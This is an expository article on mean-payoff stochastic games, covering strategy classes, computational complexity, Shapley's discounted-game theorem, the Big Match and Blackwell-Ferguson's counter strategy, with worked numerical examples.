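# Mean-payoff stochastic games: how hard they are to solve and when simple strategies are nearly optimal

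## The games and how simplicity and difficulty are measured

A stochastic game is played in stages. At each stage the game is in one of several states, and each player picks an action. The state and the actions together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. In Shapley's version, play had some chance of stopping at every stage, so it eventually ended and the expected total reward was finite (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). If play never stops, the total can grow without limit, so it is natural to compare the long-run average reward per stage instead. A game with that payoff is called a mean-payoff stochastic game, or limit-average game.

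Such games describe long-running contests in which each move affects the situation the players face next. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, list applications from radio networks and attacks on cryptocurrency protocols to submarine warfare and the evolution of cooperation. A player must weigh reward now against a better position later, and there is no last stage from which to plan backwards. This raises two questions: how complicated a strategy must be to play nearly optimally, and how much computation it takes to find the game's value.

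### The model

A finite two-player stochastic game has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions for each player. Each state s and pair of actions a and b determine a reward r(s, a, b) and a probability distribution over the next state. Unless the players have separate rewards, the game is zero-sum, and player 2 pays the reward to player 1.

At each stage, both players see the current state, and each chooses an action without knowing the other's choice. Player 2 then pays player 1 the reward, both see the two actions, and the next state is drawn at random from the distribution for that state and those actions.

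The first example is a variant of matching pennies that Hugh Everett suggested. Player 2 hides a penny, heads or tails up, and player 1 guesses which. If the guess is correct, play moves to a state "won", where player 1 receives 1 at every stage forever. If player 1 wrongly guesses "heads", play moves to a state "lost", where the reward is 0 forever. If player 1 wrongly guesses "tails", the reward is 0 for that stage and the players repeat the round. "Won" and "lost" are absorbing states, meaning that play never leaves them.

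Everett's game is a simultaneous-move game, which computer scientists call a concurrent game. In a turn-based game, or game of perfect information, at most one player has a choice in each state. A turn-based game can be drawn as a graph in which a token moves along arrows. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) uses this picture, with each point belonging to the maximising player, the minimising player or chance. Without chance points, the game is deterministic. If only one player ever has a choice, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single person acting under uncertainty.

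### Payoffs, value and near-optimal play

If the rewards along a play are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the mean payoff is the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T grows. This limit may not exist. For example, a player who can choose between rewards 0 and 1 could take one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, and the running average would keep swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The usual definition therefore takes the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which is 1/3 here. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recall that using the limit superior instead does not change the value of any game.

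The discounted payoff is λr₁ + λ(1−λ)r₂ + λ(1−λ)²r₃ + …, where the discount rate λ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the discounted payoff is on the same scale as the mean payoff. A rate of 1/2 gives the first reward half the weight, and a rate near 0 describes patient players. Many computer scientists instead use the discount factor 1−λ, which is near 1 for patient players.

A state has value v if, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that secures an expected payoff of at least v − ε against every strategy of player 2, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most v + ε against every strategy of player 1. Equivalently, v = sup_σ inf_τ E[payoff] = inf_τ sup_σ E[payoff], where σ and τ range over all strategies of players 1 and 2. A strategy that meets its player's bound is ε-optimal, and one that meets it with ε = 0 is optimal. Mertens and Neyman proved in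 1981 that every state of a finite game has a value for the mean payoff. Hansen and colleagues use a stronger definition of the value, which also requires the ε-optimal strategy to come within ε of the value in every finite version of the game that is long enough.

Everett's game shows why the ε is needed. Suppose player 1 guesses "heads" with probability ε in every round. If the penny lies tails up, player 1 wins at once with probability 1 − ε. If it always lies heads up, player 1 wins with probability ε in each round and otherwise plays again, so eventually wins. The value is therefore 1, but no strategy guarantees exactly 1. Player 2 can hide heads until the first round in which player 1 would guess "heads" with positive probability, then hide tails in that round, so that player 1 loses with positive probability. If there is no such round, player 2 hides heads forever and player 1 gets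 nothing.

When the players have separate rewards and the game is not zero-sum, the ε-equilibrium replaces the value. It is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game with value v, any pair of ε-optimal strategies is a 2ε-equilibrium, because the payoff lies between v − ε and v + ε and neither player can improve it beyond that range by changing strategy alone.

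### The ladder of strategies

In its most general form, a strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every possible history of play. Most research on simple strategies concerns how much of that history a player can ignore. Rock-paper-scissors repeated forever is a stochastic game with a single state, and it has example strategies for each level of memory.

| Strategy | What the action may depend on | Example in repeated rock-paper-scissors |
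|---|---|---|
| Pure stationary (positional) | The current state, with no randomness | Always play rock |
| Stationary (memoryless) | The current state, with randomness | Play each move with probability 1/3 |
| Markov | The current state and the stage number | At stage t play rock with probability 1/t, otherwise paper |
| Finite memory | The current state and one of finitely many memory states | Play the move that beats the opponent's last one |
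| Full history | Everything that has happened | Play the move that beats the opponent's most frequent one so far |

These classes of strategy cannot all be ranked from simplest to most complex. A Markov player has a clock that counts stages without limit, which finite memory cannot do, but only a finite-memory player can react to the opponent's past actions beyond their effect on the current state. Some strategies combine the clock with a few memory states. Hansen and colleagues describe all of these as memory-based strategies, in which a possibly random rule updates a memory state after each stage. In this format, stationary and Markov strategies are those with a single memory state. Researchers count either memory states or bits. For example, *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) calls a strategy with two memory states a 1-bit strategy.

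How simple a near-optimal strategy can be depends on the class of game. In turn-based games, both players have optimal pure stationary strategies. In the Big Match, a simultaneous-move game from 1957, no stationary or Markov strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff close to the value.

A stationary strategy can still be complicated because of the probabilities it uses. The patience of a stationary strategy is one divided by the smallest positive probability in it. Always playing rock has patience 1, and the uniform strategy in rock-paper-scissors has patience 3. The strategy above for Everett's game has patience 1/ε (for ε up to 1/2), because player 1 must make the risky guess rarely, with probability ε, and may wait about 1/ε rounds before making it.

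Patience matters to computation because it affects how many digits are needed to write a strategy down. A probability of 1/2ᵏ takes about k binary digits. If patience grows like 2ⁿ in a game with n states, the smallest probability takes about n digits, which is practical to write out. If patience grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, that probability takes about 2ⁿ digits, or about a trillion for a game with 40 states. *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) pairs patience with a second measure, roundedness, which is the largest denominator among the probabilities. A strategy with low roundedness is guaranteed a short description, while one with very high patience is too long to write out explicitly.

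### A game worked by hand

One example is a turn-based game without chance that has two states, a and b. In state a, Player 1 either stays, with reward 2, or moves to b, with reward 6. In state b, Player 2 either stays, with reward 1, or moves to a, with reward 0. Each player has two pure stationary strategies, so there are four strategy pairs.

Once both players fix pure stationary strategies, play eventually enters a cycle and repeats it forever. The mean payoff is then the average reward on that cycle, which Dorfman and Zwick (2026) state as a basic lemma in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*. Rewards collected before the cycle do not affect this average.

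| Player 1 in a | Player 2 in b | Mean payoff from a | Mean payoff from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Hold | 2 | 1 |
| Stay | Return | 2 | 2 |
| Cross | Hold | 1 | 1 |
| Cross | Return | (6 + 0)/2 = 3 | 3 |

Player 1 can guarantee 2 from a by staying but only 1 by crossing, because player 2 can then hold. Player 2 can keep the payoff from a to at most 2 by holding, so the value of a is 2. From b, holding gives 1 and returning gives at least 2, so player 2 holds and the value of b is 1.

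A more complex rule for when player 1 crosses would not change these numbers. If player 2 always holds, a play from a either stays in a forever and averages 2, or eventually reaches b and averages 1.

Player 1's best choice can change if the players are impatient. With discount rate λ, crossing when player 2 holds is worth 6λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 5λ, which is more than 2 when λ exceeds 1/5. At λ = 1/2, the single reward of 6 makes crossing worth 3.5. Player 1 strictly prefers to stay only when λ is below 1/5, and the discounted value of a is then 2, the same as the mean-payoff value.

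Chance makes the long-run average slightly harder to compute. Suppose that crossing still pays 6 but succeeds only half the time, and otherwise leaves play in a. If player 1 always tries to cross and player 2 always returns, play spends two thirds of its stages in a and one third in b, for an average of 4. With chance involved, any pair of pure stationary strategies produces a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. Lu and colleagues compute its long-run averages from a system of linear equations with at most twice as many unknowns as states.

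The table method does not scale. If each player controls 50 states with two choices in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ pairs of pure stationary strategies, more than 10³⁰.

### Deciding, approximating and finding a strategy

"Solving" a game can mean deciding whether the value of a state is at least a given threshold, approximating the value to within a given error ε, or producing an optimal or ε-optimal strategy. In the two-state game, one table was enough for all three tasks, but in general a solution to one need not solve the others.

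The value of a game can be irrational. The following game adapts an example from Renault (2019), *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. Both players choose "first" or "second" at the same time. If the choices differ, player 1 receives 1 in every round from then on. If both choose "second", the reward is 0 forever. If both choose "first", a fair coin toss decides whether the reward is 0 forever or they play another round. Let v be the value, and suppose player 1 chooses "first" with probability p. The expected payoff is p·v/2 + (1 − p) against "first" and p against "second". The best p makes these equal, so v = p = 1/(2 − v/2). Hence v²/2 − 2v + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is v = 2 − √2, about 0.586.

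The numbers that define this game are simple fractions, but its value, 2 − √2, and the optimal probability are both irrational. A computer can still approximate the value or compare it with a threshold. The comparison can be much harder than the approximation, because the threshold may lie extremely close to the value. Asadi and Chatterjee therefore also study a relaxed decision problem called the gap problem, in which the computer must distinguish values of at least α + ε from values of at most α − ε and may give either answer for values in between.

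Exact values are easier to recover from approximations in turn-based games without chance. Each value is the average reward along a cycle, so with integer rewards it is a fraction whose denominator is at most n, the number of states. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least 1/n², so an approximation with error below 1/(2n²) determines the exact value.

A player who knows the value may still not know how to play optimally. If the reward for holding in b is raised from 1 to 2, both states have value 2, and staying is optimal for player 1. Always returning is a best reply to staying, because the average payoff is then 2 from either state. But it is not optimal for player 2, because player 1 can switch to crossing and average 3.

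Dorfman and Zwick proved that in turn-based games without chance, finding optimal strategies when all the values are known is as hard, up to polynomial factors, as solving the game from scratch. Conversely, one optimal strategy is enough to compute every value quickly. In discounted turn-based games, by contrast, optimal strategies can be computed from the values in linear time.

### Running time and the length of numbers

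Theorists measure running time against the length of the input, which is the number of binary digits needed to write the game down. A reward of one million takes 20 digits, and a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred. If play leaves a state with that probability at each stage, it stays there for 2¹⁰⁰ stages on average, so a method that followed the game stage by stage could not finish in practice, even though the game's description fits in a few lines. Likewise, an error ε of 1/2ᴮ takes about B digits to write, so an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to 1/ε takes time exponential in B.

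An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and P is the class of decision problems with such an algorithm. Pseudo-polynomial time is a weaker guarantee, in which the running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers in the input, not just in how many digits they have. Equivalently, it is polynomial in the input length when the number N is written as N strokes. For turn-based games without chance, Zwick and Paterson reached a pseudo-polynomial bound in 1996 by computing the values of longer and longer finite games. Their method is fast when rewards are small but impractical when they have a hundred digits. Lu and colleagues showed in November 2026 that these games are in P, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists even when rewards have many digits.

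Quasipolynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential time. A typical bound is 2 to the power (log L)² for input length L. With logarithms to base 2, this equals L to the power log L, so the exponent grows slowly with L. For L = 1,024 the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an algorithm that takes 2 to the power L steps. An algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026 has a bound of this form, up to a constant in the exponent, for all turn-based mean-payoff games, including those with chance. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) reaches quasipolynomial time for simple stochastic games, the turn-based games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it.

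NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all groups. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971 (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, 2026), though most researchers believe they differ.

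The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The two-state game has both kinds of proof. The strategy "stay" proves that a is worth at least 2, and the strategy "hold" proves that it is worth at most 2. Once either strategy is fixed, the checker has only a one-player problem to solve, which is easy. Membership in both classes, written NP ∩ coNP, is good evidence that a problem is not among the hardest in NP, because otherwise NP and coNP would be equal, which few researchers expect.

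Approximating a value is a search problem because the answer is a number rather than "yes" or "no". The matching class is TFNP, which contains the search problems whose solutions always exist and can be checked in polynomial time. Every game has a value, so a number close to it always exists, but the number alone is not enough to check that it is close. A solution must therefore include evidence, such as a strategy for each player, that is short enough to write down and simple enough to verify. For simultaneous-move games, where tiny probabilities and unbounded memory make this difficult, Asadi and Chatterjee were the first to find such evidence, in 2026.

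PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input length, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, because a machine with polynomial memory can try every short proof in turn, erasing each before writing the next.

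## Discounted games and the Big Match, 1953 to 1968

The theory began in 1953, when Shapley proved that every discounted game has a value and that both players can play optimally with stationary strategies. In 1957 Gillette studied the mean payoff and described a small game, the Big Match, in which no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than the lowest possible payoff. It was unclear whether this game had a value until David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that it does.

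### Shapley's theorem

A game with a single stage is a matrix game. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they meet. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite matrix game has a value if the players may randomise. The value of the matrix A is written val[A].

Shapley reduced the infinite game to games of this kind. Suppose the players already knew the value v(s′) of every state s′. In state s, the actions a and b bring player 1 the reward r(s, a, b), which has weight λ, and then a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b), whose value has weight 1 − λ. The value of s should therefore satisfy

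v(s) = val[ λ r(s, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ],

where the sum runs over s′, the rows of the matrix are the actions a, and the columns are the actions b.

The unknown values stand on both sides, so it is not obvious that the equation has a solution, or only one. The right-hand side can be read as a map T that turns any guess u of the values into a new guess Tu. This is the Shapley operator of the discounted game, and it brings any two guesses closer together. If every entry of a matrix rises by at most d, its value rises by at most d, because each mixed action of player 2 costs at most d more than before. The values of two matrices of the same shape therefore differ by no more than the largest difference between their entries. Now take two guesses u and w that differ by at most d in every state. The rewards in the two matrices are the same, and an average of the differences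 u(s′) − w(s′) cannot exceed d, so the entries differ by at most (1 − λ)d. Hence

max |Tu(s) − Tw(s)| ≤ (1 − λ) max |u(s) − w(s)|,

with both maxima over all states s. A map with such a bound is a contraction. Applied again and again to any starting guess, it converges to a vector v with Tv = v. There cannot be a second such vector, because T would have to bring the two closer together while leaving both where they are.

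The solution v also gives the strategies. In each state s, let player 1 use an optimal mixed action of the matrix game built from v. Then at every stage t, whatever player 2 does and however much of the past player 2 remembers,

E[ λ r_t + (1 − λ) v(s_{t+1}) ] ≥ v(s_t),

where the expectation is conditional on the play so far. Chaining this inequality over the first n stages shows that the discounted rewards of those stages, plus (1 − λ)ⁿ times the expected value of the state then reached, come to at least v(s₁). The last term vanishes as n grows, so player 1 secures v(s₁). The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that player 2 can hold player 1 to v(s₁). Both strategies are stationary, and they are optimal against every opponent, including one who uses the full history.

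Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, retraces the proof in Shapley's original setting, where play stops with positive probability after every pair of actions. If s is the smallest of these probabilities and no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total reward is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s, and the contraction factor is 1 − s. A discounted game corresponds to stopping with probability λ at every stage, so the expected total reward is 1/λ times the discounted payoff.

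The proof doubles as an algorithm, but its speed depends on λ. At λ = 1/2, ten applications of T reduce the error at least a thousandfold. At λ = 0.001 the same guarantee takes about 6,900 applications. With no discounting at all, the Shapley operator is

Ψ(u)(s) = val[ r(s, a, b) + Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) u(s′) ].

This map is only nonexpansive, meaning it never increases the largest difference between two guesses but need not reduce it. Applying it n times to the zero vector gives the value of the total reward over n stages, as Renault notes. The map may have no fixed point. For example, in a game with one state and a constant reward of 1, Ψ adds 1 to any guess.

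### Gillette's game

Thuijsman, in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, credits Everett and Gillette, both in 1957, with the first study of undiscounted rewards. In Gillette's Big Match, player 2 chooses L or R at every stage, and player 1 tries to predict the choice. The reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. If player 1 predicts R, the game continues. If player 1 predicts L, the game effectively stops, because the reward at that stage is repeated at every later stage.

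| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Player 1 continues | 0, and play goes on | 1, and play goes on |

Player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage, since the expected reward is then 1/2 at each stage whatever player 1 does. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, gives a short proof that player 2 cannot do better. For any strategy of player 2, let q_t be the probability that it plays L at stage t if player 1 has always continued. If q_t never exceeds 1/2, player 1 can continue forever and expect at least 1/2 at every stage. Otherwise, player 1 can stop at the first stage where q_t exceeds 1/2, which wins with probability above 1/2.

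So if the game has a value, it is 1/2. But in this argument player 1 knows player 2's strategy and replies to it. After 1957 it was still open whether player 1 could guarantee nearly 1/2 without knowing player 2's strategy.

### The discounted Big Match

With discounting, Shapley's equation answers the question. Let v be the discounted value of the state in which play is still going on. If player 1 stops with probability p, the expected payoff is

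- p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)v against L,
- (1 − p)(λ + (1 − λ)v) against R.

These are equal when p = (1 − p)λ, that is, when p = λ/(1 + λ). If player 2 plays L with probability q, stopping is worth q and continuing is worth (1 − q)λ + (1 − λ)v. Setting both equal to v gives v = q and v = 1 − q, so v = q = 1/2. The discounted value is 1/2 for every λ, and Thuijsman notes that these stationary optimal strategies are the only ones.

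In the Big Match, the Shapley operator maps a guess v for the value of the undecided state to (λ + (1 − λ)v)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/2, a starting guess of 0 becomes 1/3, then 4/9, then 13/27, and each step cuts the distance to the true value, 1/2, to a third. At λ = 0, the operator maps every v between 0 and 1 to itself, so its fixed-point equation no longer determines the value.

Player 1's optimal strategy also breaks down as λ approaches 0. Player 2's coin toss does not depend on λ, but player 1 stops with probability 1/3 at λ = 1/2, 1/101 at λ = 0.01 and 1/1001 at λ = 0.001. In the limit player 1 never stops, and player 2 can then play L at every stage, for a payoff of 0.

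Picking a small λ and keeping the strategy that is optimal for it does not help either. Suppose player 1 stops with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage while the true discount rate is μ. Player 2 has a pure stationary best reply to this stationary strategy, so only two replies need checking. Player 1 gets λ/(λ + μ) if player 2 always plays L and μ/(λ + μ) if player 2 always plays R. With λ = μ both are 1/2. If λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.0001, player 1 is guaranteed only about 0.01. The stopping probability has to match the true discount rate, and the mean payoff corresponds to the limit as that rate goes to 0.

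The same difficulty takes another form when the number of stages is known. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* (2018) gives player 1's optimal rule, which is to stop with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain. In a game of a hundred stages, this probability rises from 1/101 in the first stage to 1/2 in the last. Player 1 does not need to remember player 2's actions but must know when the game will end.

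### Why a fixed schedule of stopping fails

A Markov strategy may use the stage number, so player 1 could try to do well over all horizons at once by stopping with smaller and smaller probability. In the Big Match such a strategy is a list p₁, p₂, p₃, …, where p_t is the probability of stopping at stage t if play is still going on. A stationary strategy is the special case in which all the p_t are equal. Every such list guarantees player 1 a mean payoff of exactly 0, for a reason that depends on whether the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite or finite.

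Suppose the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. The probability that play continues through stage t is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_t). Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + p_t)), which tends to 0. Player 1 therefore eventually stops with probability 1. Player 2 plays R at every stage, so Player 1 stops against R and the mean payoff is 0.

If the p_t have a finite sum, then for any ε > 0 there is a stage N such that the p_t from stage N on add up to at most ε. Player 2 plays R before stage N and L from then on. If player 1 stops before N, the payoff is 0 forever. If player 1 never stops, every reward from stage N on is 0, so the mean payoff is 0. Player 1 wins only by stopping at stage N or later, which has probability at most ε.

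Stationary strategies fail too, because a constant p > 0 falls under the first case and p = 0 under the second. The proof also rules out every other strategy that ignores player 2's past actions, including those that depend on the stage number, because each amounts to a probability distribution over the stage at which player 1 stops.

Player 2's past choices are useful to player 1 even if they do not predict future ones. They let player 1 adjust the risk of stopping, so that player 2 cannot plan around a schedule fixed in advance. A mistaken argument holds that the past is irrelevant because rewards already received do not affect the long-run average, so player 1 always faces the same game as at the start. This leads to the false conclusion that player 1 can guarantee nothing. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* describes the argument as an appeal to the principle of sunk cost.

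In Everett's penny game, player 1 also had to take occasional risks, but a stationary strategy was enough because the safer guess could also end the game with a win. Player 1 therefore lost nothing by making the risky guess at a constant small rate. In the Big Match, only the risky action can end the game.

### The strategy of Blackwell and Ferguson

Blackwell and Ferguson gave player 1 a counter. Choose a positive whole number M. The counter h starts at M, rises by 1 whenever player 2 plays R, and falls by 1 whenever player 2 plays L. At each stage player 1 stops with probability

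1/(h + 1)².

In Renault's notation this is 1/(m + M + 1)², where m is the number of times player 2 has played R minus the number of times player 2 has played L. When player 2 plays R often, player 1 collects rewards of 1 and has little reason to stop, so the stopping probability falls. When player 2 plays L often, player 1 earns nothing but has a good chance of winning by stopping, so the probability rises. At h = 0 player 1 stops for certain.

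If player 2 always plays R, the chance that player 1 never stops is M/(M + 1), so the mean payoff is 3/4 when M = 3. If player 2 always plays L, player 1 stops within M + 1 stages and gets 1. The stopping probabilities have a finite sum in the first case and make stopping certain in the second, and no fixed schedule of stopping probabilities can do both.

The table shows the strategy with M = 3 against a more cunning opponent. Player 2 plays R twice to make player 1 cautious, switches to L, and returns to R at stage 8, when player 1 is certain to stop.

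| Stage | Player 2 plays | Counter h | Stopping probability | Chance that play ends here | Payoff if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 3 | 1/16 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 2 | R | 4 | 1/25 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| 3 | L | 5 | 1/36 | 0.0250 | 1 |
| 4 | L | 4 | 1/25 | 0.0350 | 1 |
| 5 | L | 3 | 1/16 | 0.0525 | 1 |
| 6 | L | 2 | 1/9 | 0.0875 | 1 |
| 7 | L | 1 | 1/4 | 0.1750 | 1 |
| 8 | R | 0 | 1 | 0.5250 | 0 |

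Player 1 wins with probability 0.0250 + 0.0350 + 0.0525 + 0.0875 + 0.1750 = 0.375, or 3/8. Player 1 also wins with probability 3/8 if player 2 instead alternates R and L forever.

The agreement is no accident. Give each counter value h the number f(h) = h/(2(h + 1)), so that f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1/4, f(2) = 1/3, f(3) = 3/8, and later values approach 1/2. For h of at least 1, two identities hold:

- if player 2 plays R, (1 − 1/(h + 1)²) · f(h + 1) = f(h),
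- if player 2 plays L, 1/(h + 1)² + (1 − 1/(h + 1)²) · f(h − 1) = f(h).

At h = 3, for instance, R gives 15/16 × 2/5 = 3/8, and L gives 1/16 + 15/16 × 1/3 = 3/8. We can track a score that equals f(h) while play goes on, 1 after a stop against L and 0 after a stop against R. By the identities, player 2's choice does not change the expected score, except at h = 0, where L gives player 1 a certain win. The expected score therefore never drops below its starting value f(M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

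It remains to connect the score to the rewards. While play goes on, the counter cannot fall below 0, so player 2 has played L at most M times more often than R. In n stages of continued play player 1 has therefore collected at least (n − M)/2, which is a reward of 1/2 per stage apart from a fixed loss of M/2. The score f(h) is always below 1/2, so counting each of these stages as 1/2 can only raise the total. Putting the two facts together, Renault proves that against every strategy of player 2 and for every number of stages T,

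expected average reward over the first T stages ≥ M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

It is enough to check fixed sequences of L and R for player 2. As long as play goes on, player 2 has only seen player 1 continue, so a deterministic strategy for player 2 is such a sequence, and a random strategy is a mixture of them.

With M = 99 the first term is 0.495, and after 9,900 stages the guarantee is 0.49. As M grows, the first term approaches 1/2, so player 1 can come within any ε of 1/2, and the Big Match has the value 1/2. For a given ε, the same strategy works in every sufficiently long game, so player 1 need not know how long the game will last. It also works for the mean payoff of the infinite game, because if play never stops, the long-run average is at least 1/2, and the bound M/(2(M + 1)) on the expected score still holds.

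The exact stopping rule is not essential. Thuijsman gives another rule of the same type, which stops with probability ε²(1 − ε)ᵏ, where k is how many more times player 2 has played R than L, or 0 if L has been played more often. This probability falls faster as R accumulates but does not rise when player 2 plays L more often than R. Hansen and colleagues state that any strategy guaranteeing player 1 more than 0 in the long run must depend on past play. Blackwell and Ferguson's counter can grow without limit, and later researchers studied how little memory could replace it.

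### Averages that start late

The guarantee depends on how the long run is measured. Neyman considers every way of averaging an infinite stream of rewards that gives the same result when the whole stream shifts by one stage. The mean payoff has this property, but so does an average over longer and longer windows that begin later and later. (Neyman uses ultrafilters, a device that assigns a limit to every bounded sequence, to make such averages well defined when the ordinary limit does not exist.)

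Under some of these averages, player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0, even with strategies that use the full history. Suppose player 2 plays L independently with a small probability p at each stage. Player 1 then wins by stopping against L with probability at most p. If play never stops, runs of L of every length occur, and an average that looks only at those runs gives 0, although L is rare overall.

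In this argument the average is chosen after player 1's strategy. Neyman's stronger result uses a single average fixed in advance. For every strategy of player 1 and every δ > 0, player 2 has a sequence of L and R that keeps the payoff below δ. Player 2 can still hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, and no strategy of player 2 guarantees less, so the Big Match has no value under this average. If this average is mixed with the ordinary one, with weight α on the ordinary average, player 1 can guarantee exactly α/(1 + α), which is 1/2 at α = 1, 1/3 at α = 1/2 and 0 at α = 0.

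Stationary strategies do not have this weakness. Neyman shows that a stationary strategy guarantees the same payoff under every average of this kind. So if both players have stationary strategies that are ε-optimal for the mean payoff, those strategies are also ε-optimal under all the other averages.

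## Games in which stationary strategies suffice, 1957 to 1985

Stationary strategies are not enough in the Big Match because it combines several features. Both players choose at once, a stop sends play to a state it never leaves, player 2's choice at that moment decides which state that is, and player 1 can collect rewards for as long as play goes on. Between 1957 and 1985 mathematicians identified seven classes of game that lack at least one of these features and in which stationary strategies are optimal, or at least ε-optimal, for the mean payoff. Vrieze points out two practical advantages of such strategies in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*. A player needs only one rule per state, and the strategy remains ε-optimal if the players see only the current state and not each other's past actions.

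### Turn-based games

Gillette stated in 1957 that both players have optimal stationary strategies in every turn-based game. The statement was right, but the proof relied on an incorrect extension of a theorem by Hardy and Littlewood that links discounted sums to long-run averages. According to Vrieze's *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (1987), Liggett and Lippman pointed out the error in 1969. They also proved Gillette's statement, with optimal strategies that are pure as well as stationary.

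The argument starts from the discounted game. If only one player has a choice in a state, the matrix in Shapley's equation has a single row or a single column, so the player with the choice simply picks the best entry. Both players therefore have pure stationary optimal strategies for every discount rate λ. Now fix a pair of pure stationary strategies, f for player 1 and g for player 2. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under this pair and r the vector of rewards. The discounted payoffs from the various states are the entries of

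γ_λ(f, g) = λ (I − (1 − λ)P)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. Each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in λ. As λ tends to 0, it tends to the mean payoff of the pair from that state.

Two different ratios of polynomials can be equal at only finitely many values of λ, and the game has only finitely many pure stationary pairs. So there is some λ₀ > 0 below which the payoffs of different pairs never cross, and their ranking stays the same all the way down to 0. If the pair (f*, g*) is optimal at one rate below λ₀, then

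γ_λ(f, g*) ≤ γ_λ(f*, g*) ≤ γ_λ(f*, g)

for all pure stationary f and g and for every λ below λ₀. Letting λ tend to 0 gives the same inequalities for the mean payoff. An opponent might still hope to gain from memory or randomness. But once player 1 has settled on f*, player 2 faces a Markov decision process, where some pure stationary reply is always among the best. The same holds with the players exchanged, so f* and g* are optimal against every opponent.

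The two-state game of the first section has four pairs of pure stationary strategies. From state a, the payoff is 2 if player 1 stays, 1 + 5λ if player 1 crosses and player 2 holds, and 6/(2 − λ) if player 1 crosses and player 2 returns. Across both starting states, the payoff curves cross at λ = 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5. The smallest of these is λ₀ = 1/5. "Stay" and "hold" are optimal at λ = 0.1, which is below λ₀, so they are also optimal at every smaller rate and for the mean payoff.

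A strategy that is optimal for all sufficiently small discount rates is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell's 1962 work on one-player games. Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* gives the expansion behind the idea. On the scale used here, the discounted payoff of a fixed stationary strategy in a one-player game is its mean payoff, plus λ times a correction u, plus terms that vanish faster than λ. The correction measures what the player gains or loses before play settles down. A Blackwell-optimal strategy is also optimal for the mean payoff, but the converse fails. For example, suppose a player can either receive 1 once and then 0 forever, or receive 0 from the start. Both choices are optimal for the mean payoff, but only the first is Blackwell optimal.

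In the Big Match, player 2's coin toss is optimal at every λ, so it is Blackwell optimal. Player 1 has no Blackwell optimal strategy, because the optimal stopping probability changes with λ. The argument for turn-based games does not apply here because player 1 must choose among infinitely many mixed strategies.

The threshold λ₀ can be extremely small. Suppose a lone player chooses between a reward of 1/2 forever and waiting without reward for a prize, which arrives with probability q at each stage and then pays 1 forever. Waiting gives the higher mean payoff, but it gives the higher discounted payoff only when λ is below q/(1 + q), which is about 1/2¹⁰⁰ when q = 1/2¹⁰⁰. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues therefore computes, for each game, an interval of rates on which the relevant comparisons no longer change, rather than using one small rate for all games.

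### A proof by cycles for games without chance

In 1979 Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, in *Positional Strategies for Mean Payoff Games*, proved the theorem for turn-based games without chance, without using discounting. They compared the infinite game with a finite one that stops when play first returns to a state. Player 2 then pays player 1 the average reward on the cycle just closed. Because the finite game must end, it can be solved by backward induction. In the two-state game, staying in state a closes a cycle with average 2, while crossing lets player 2 hold and close a cycle with average 1. The value from a is therefore 2, as in the infinite game.

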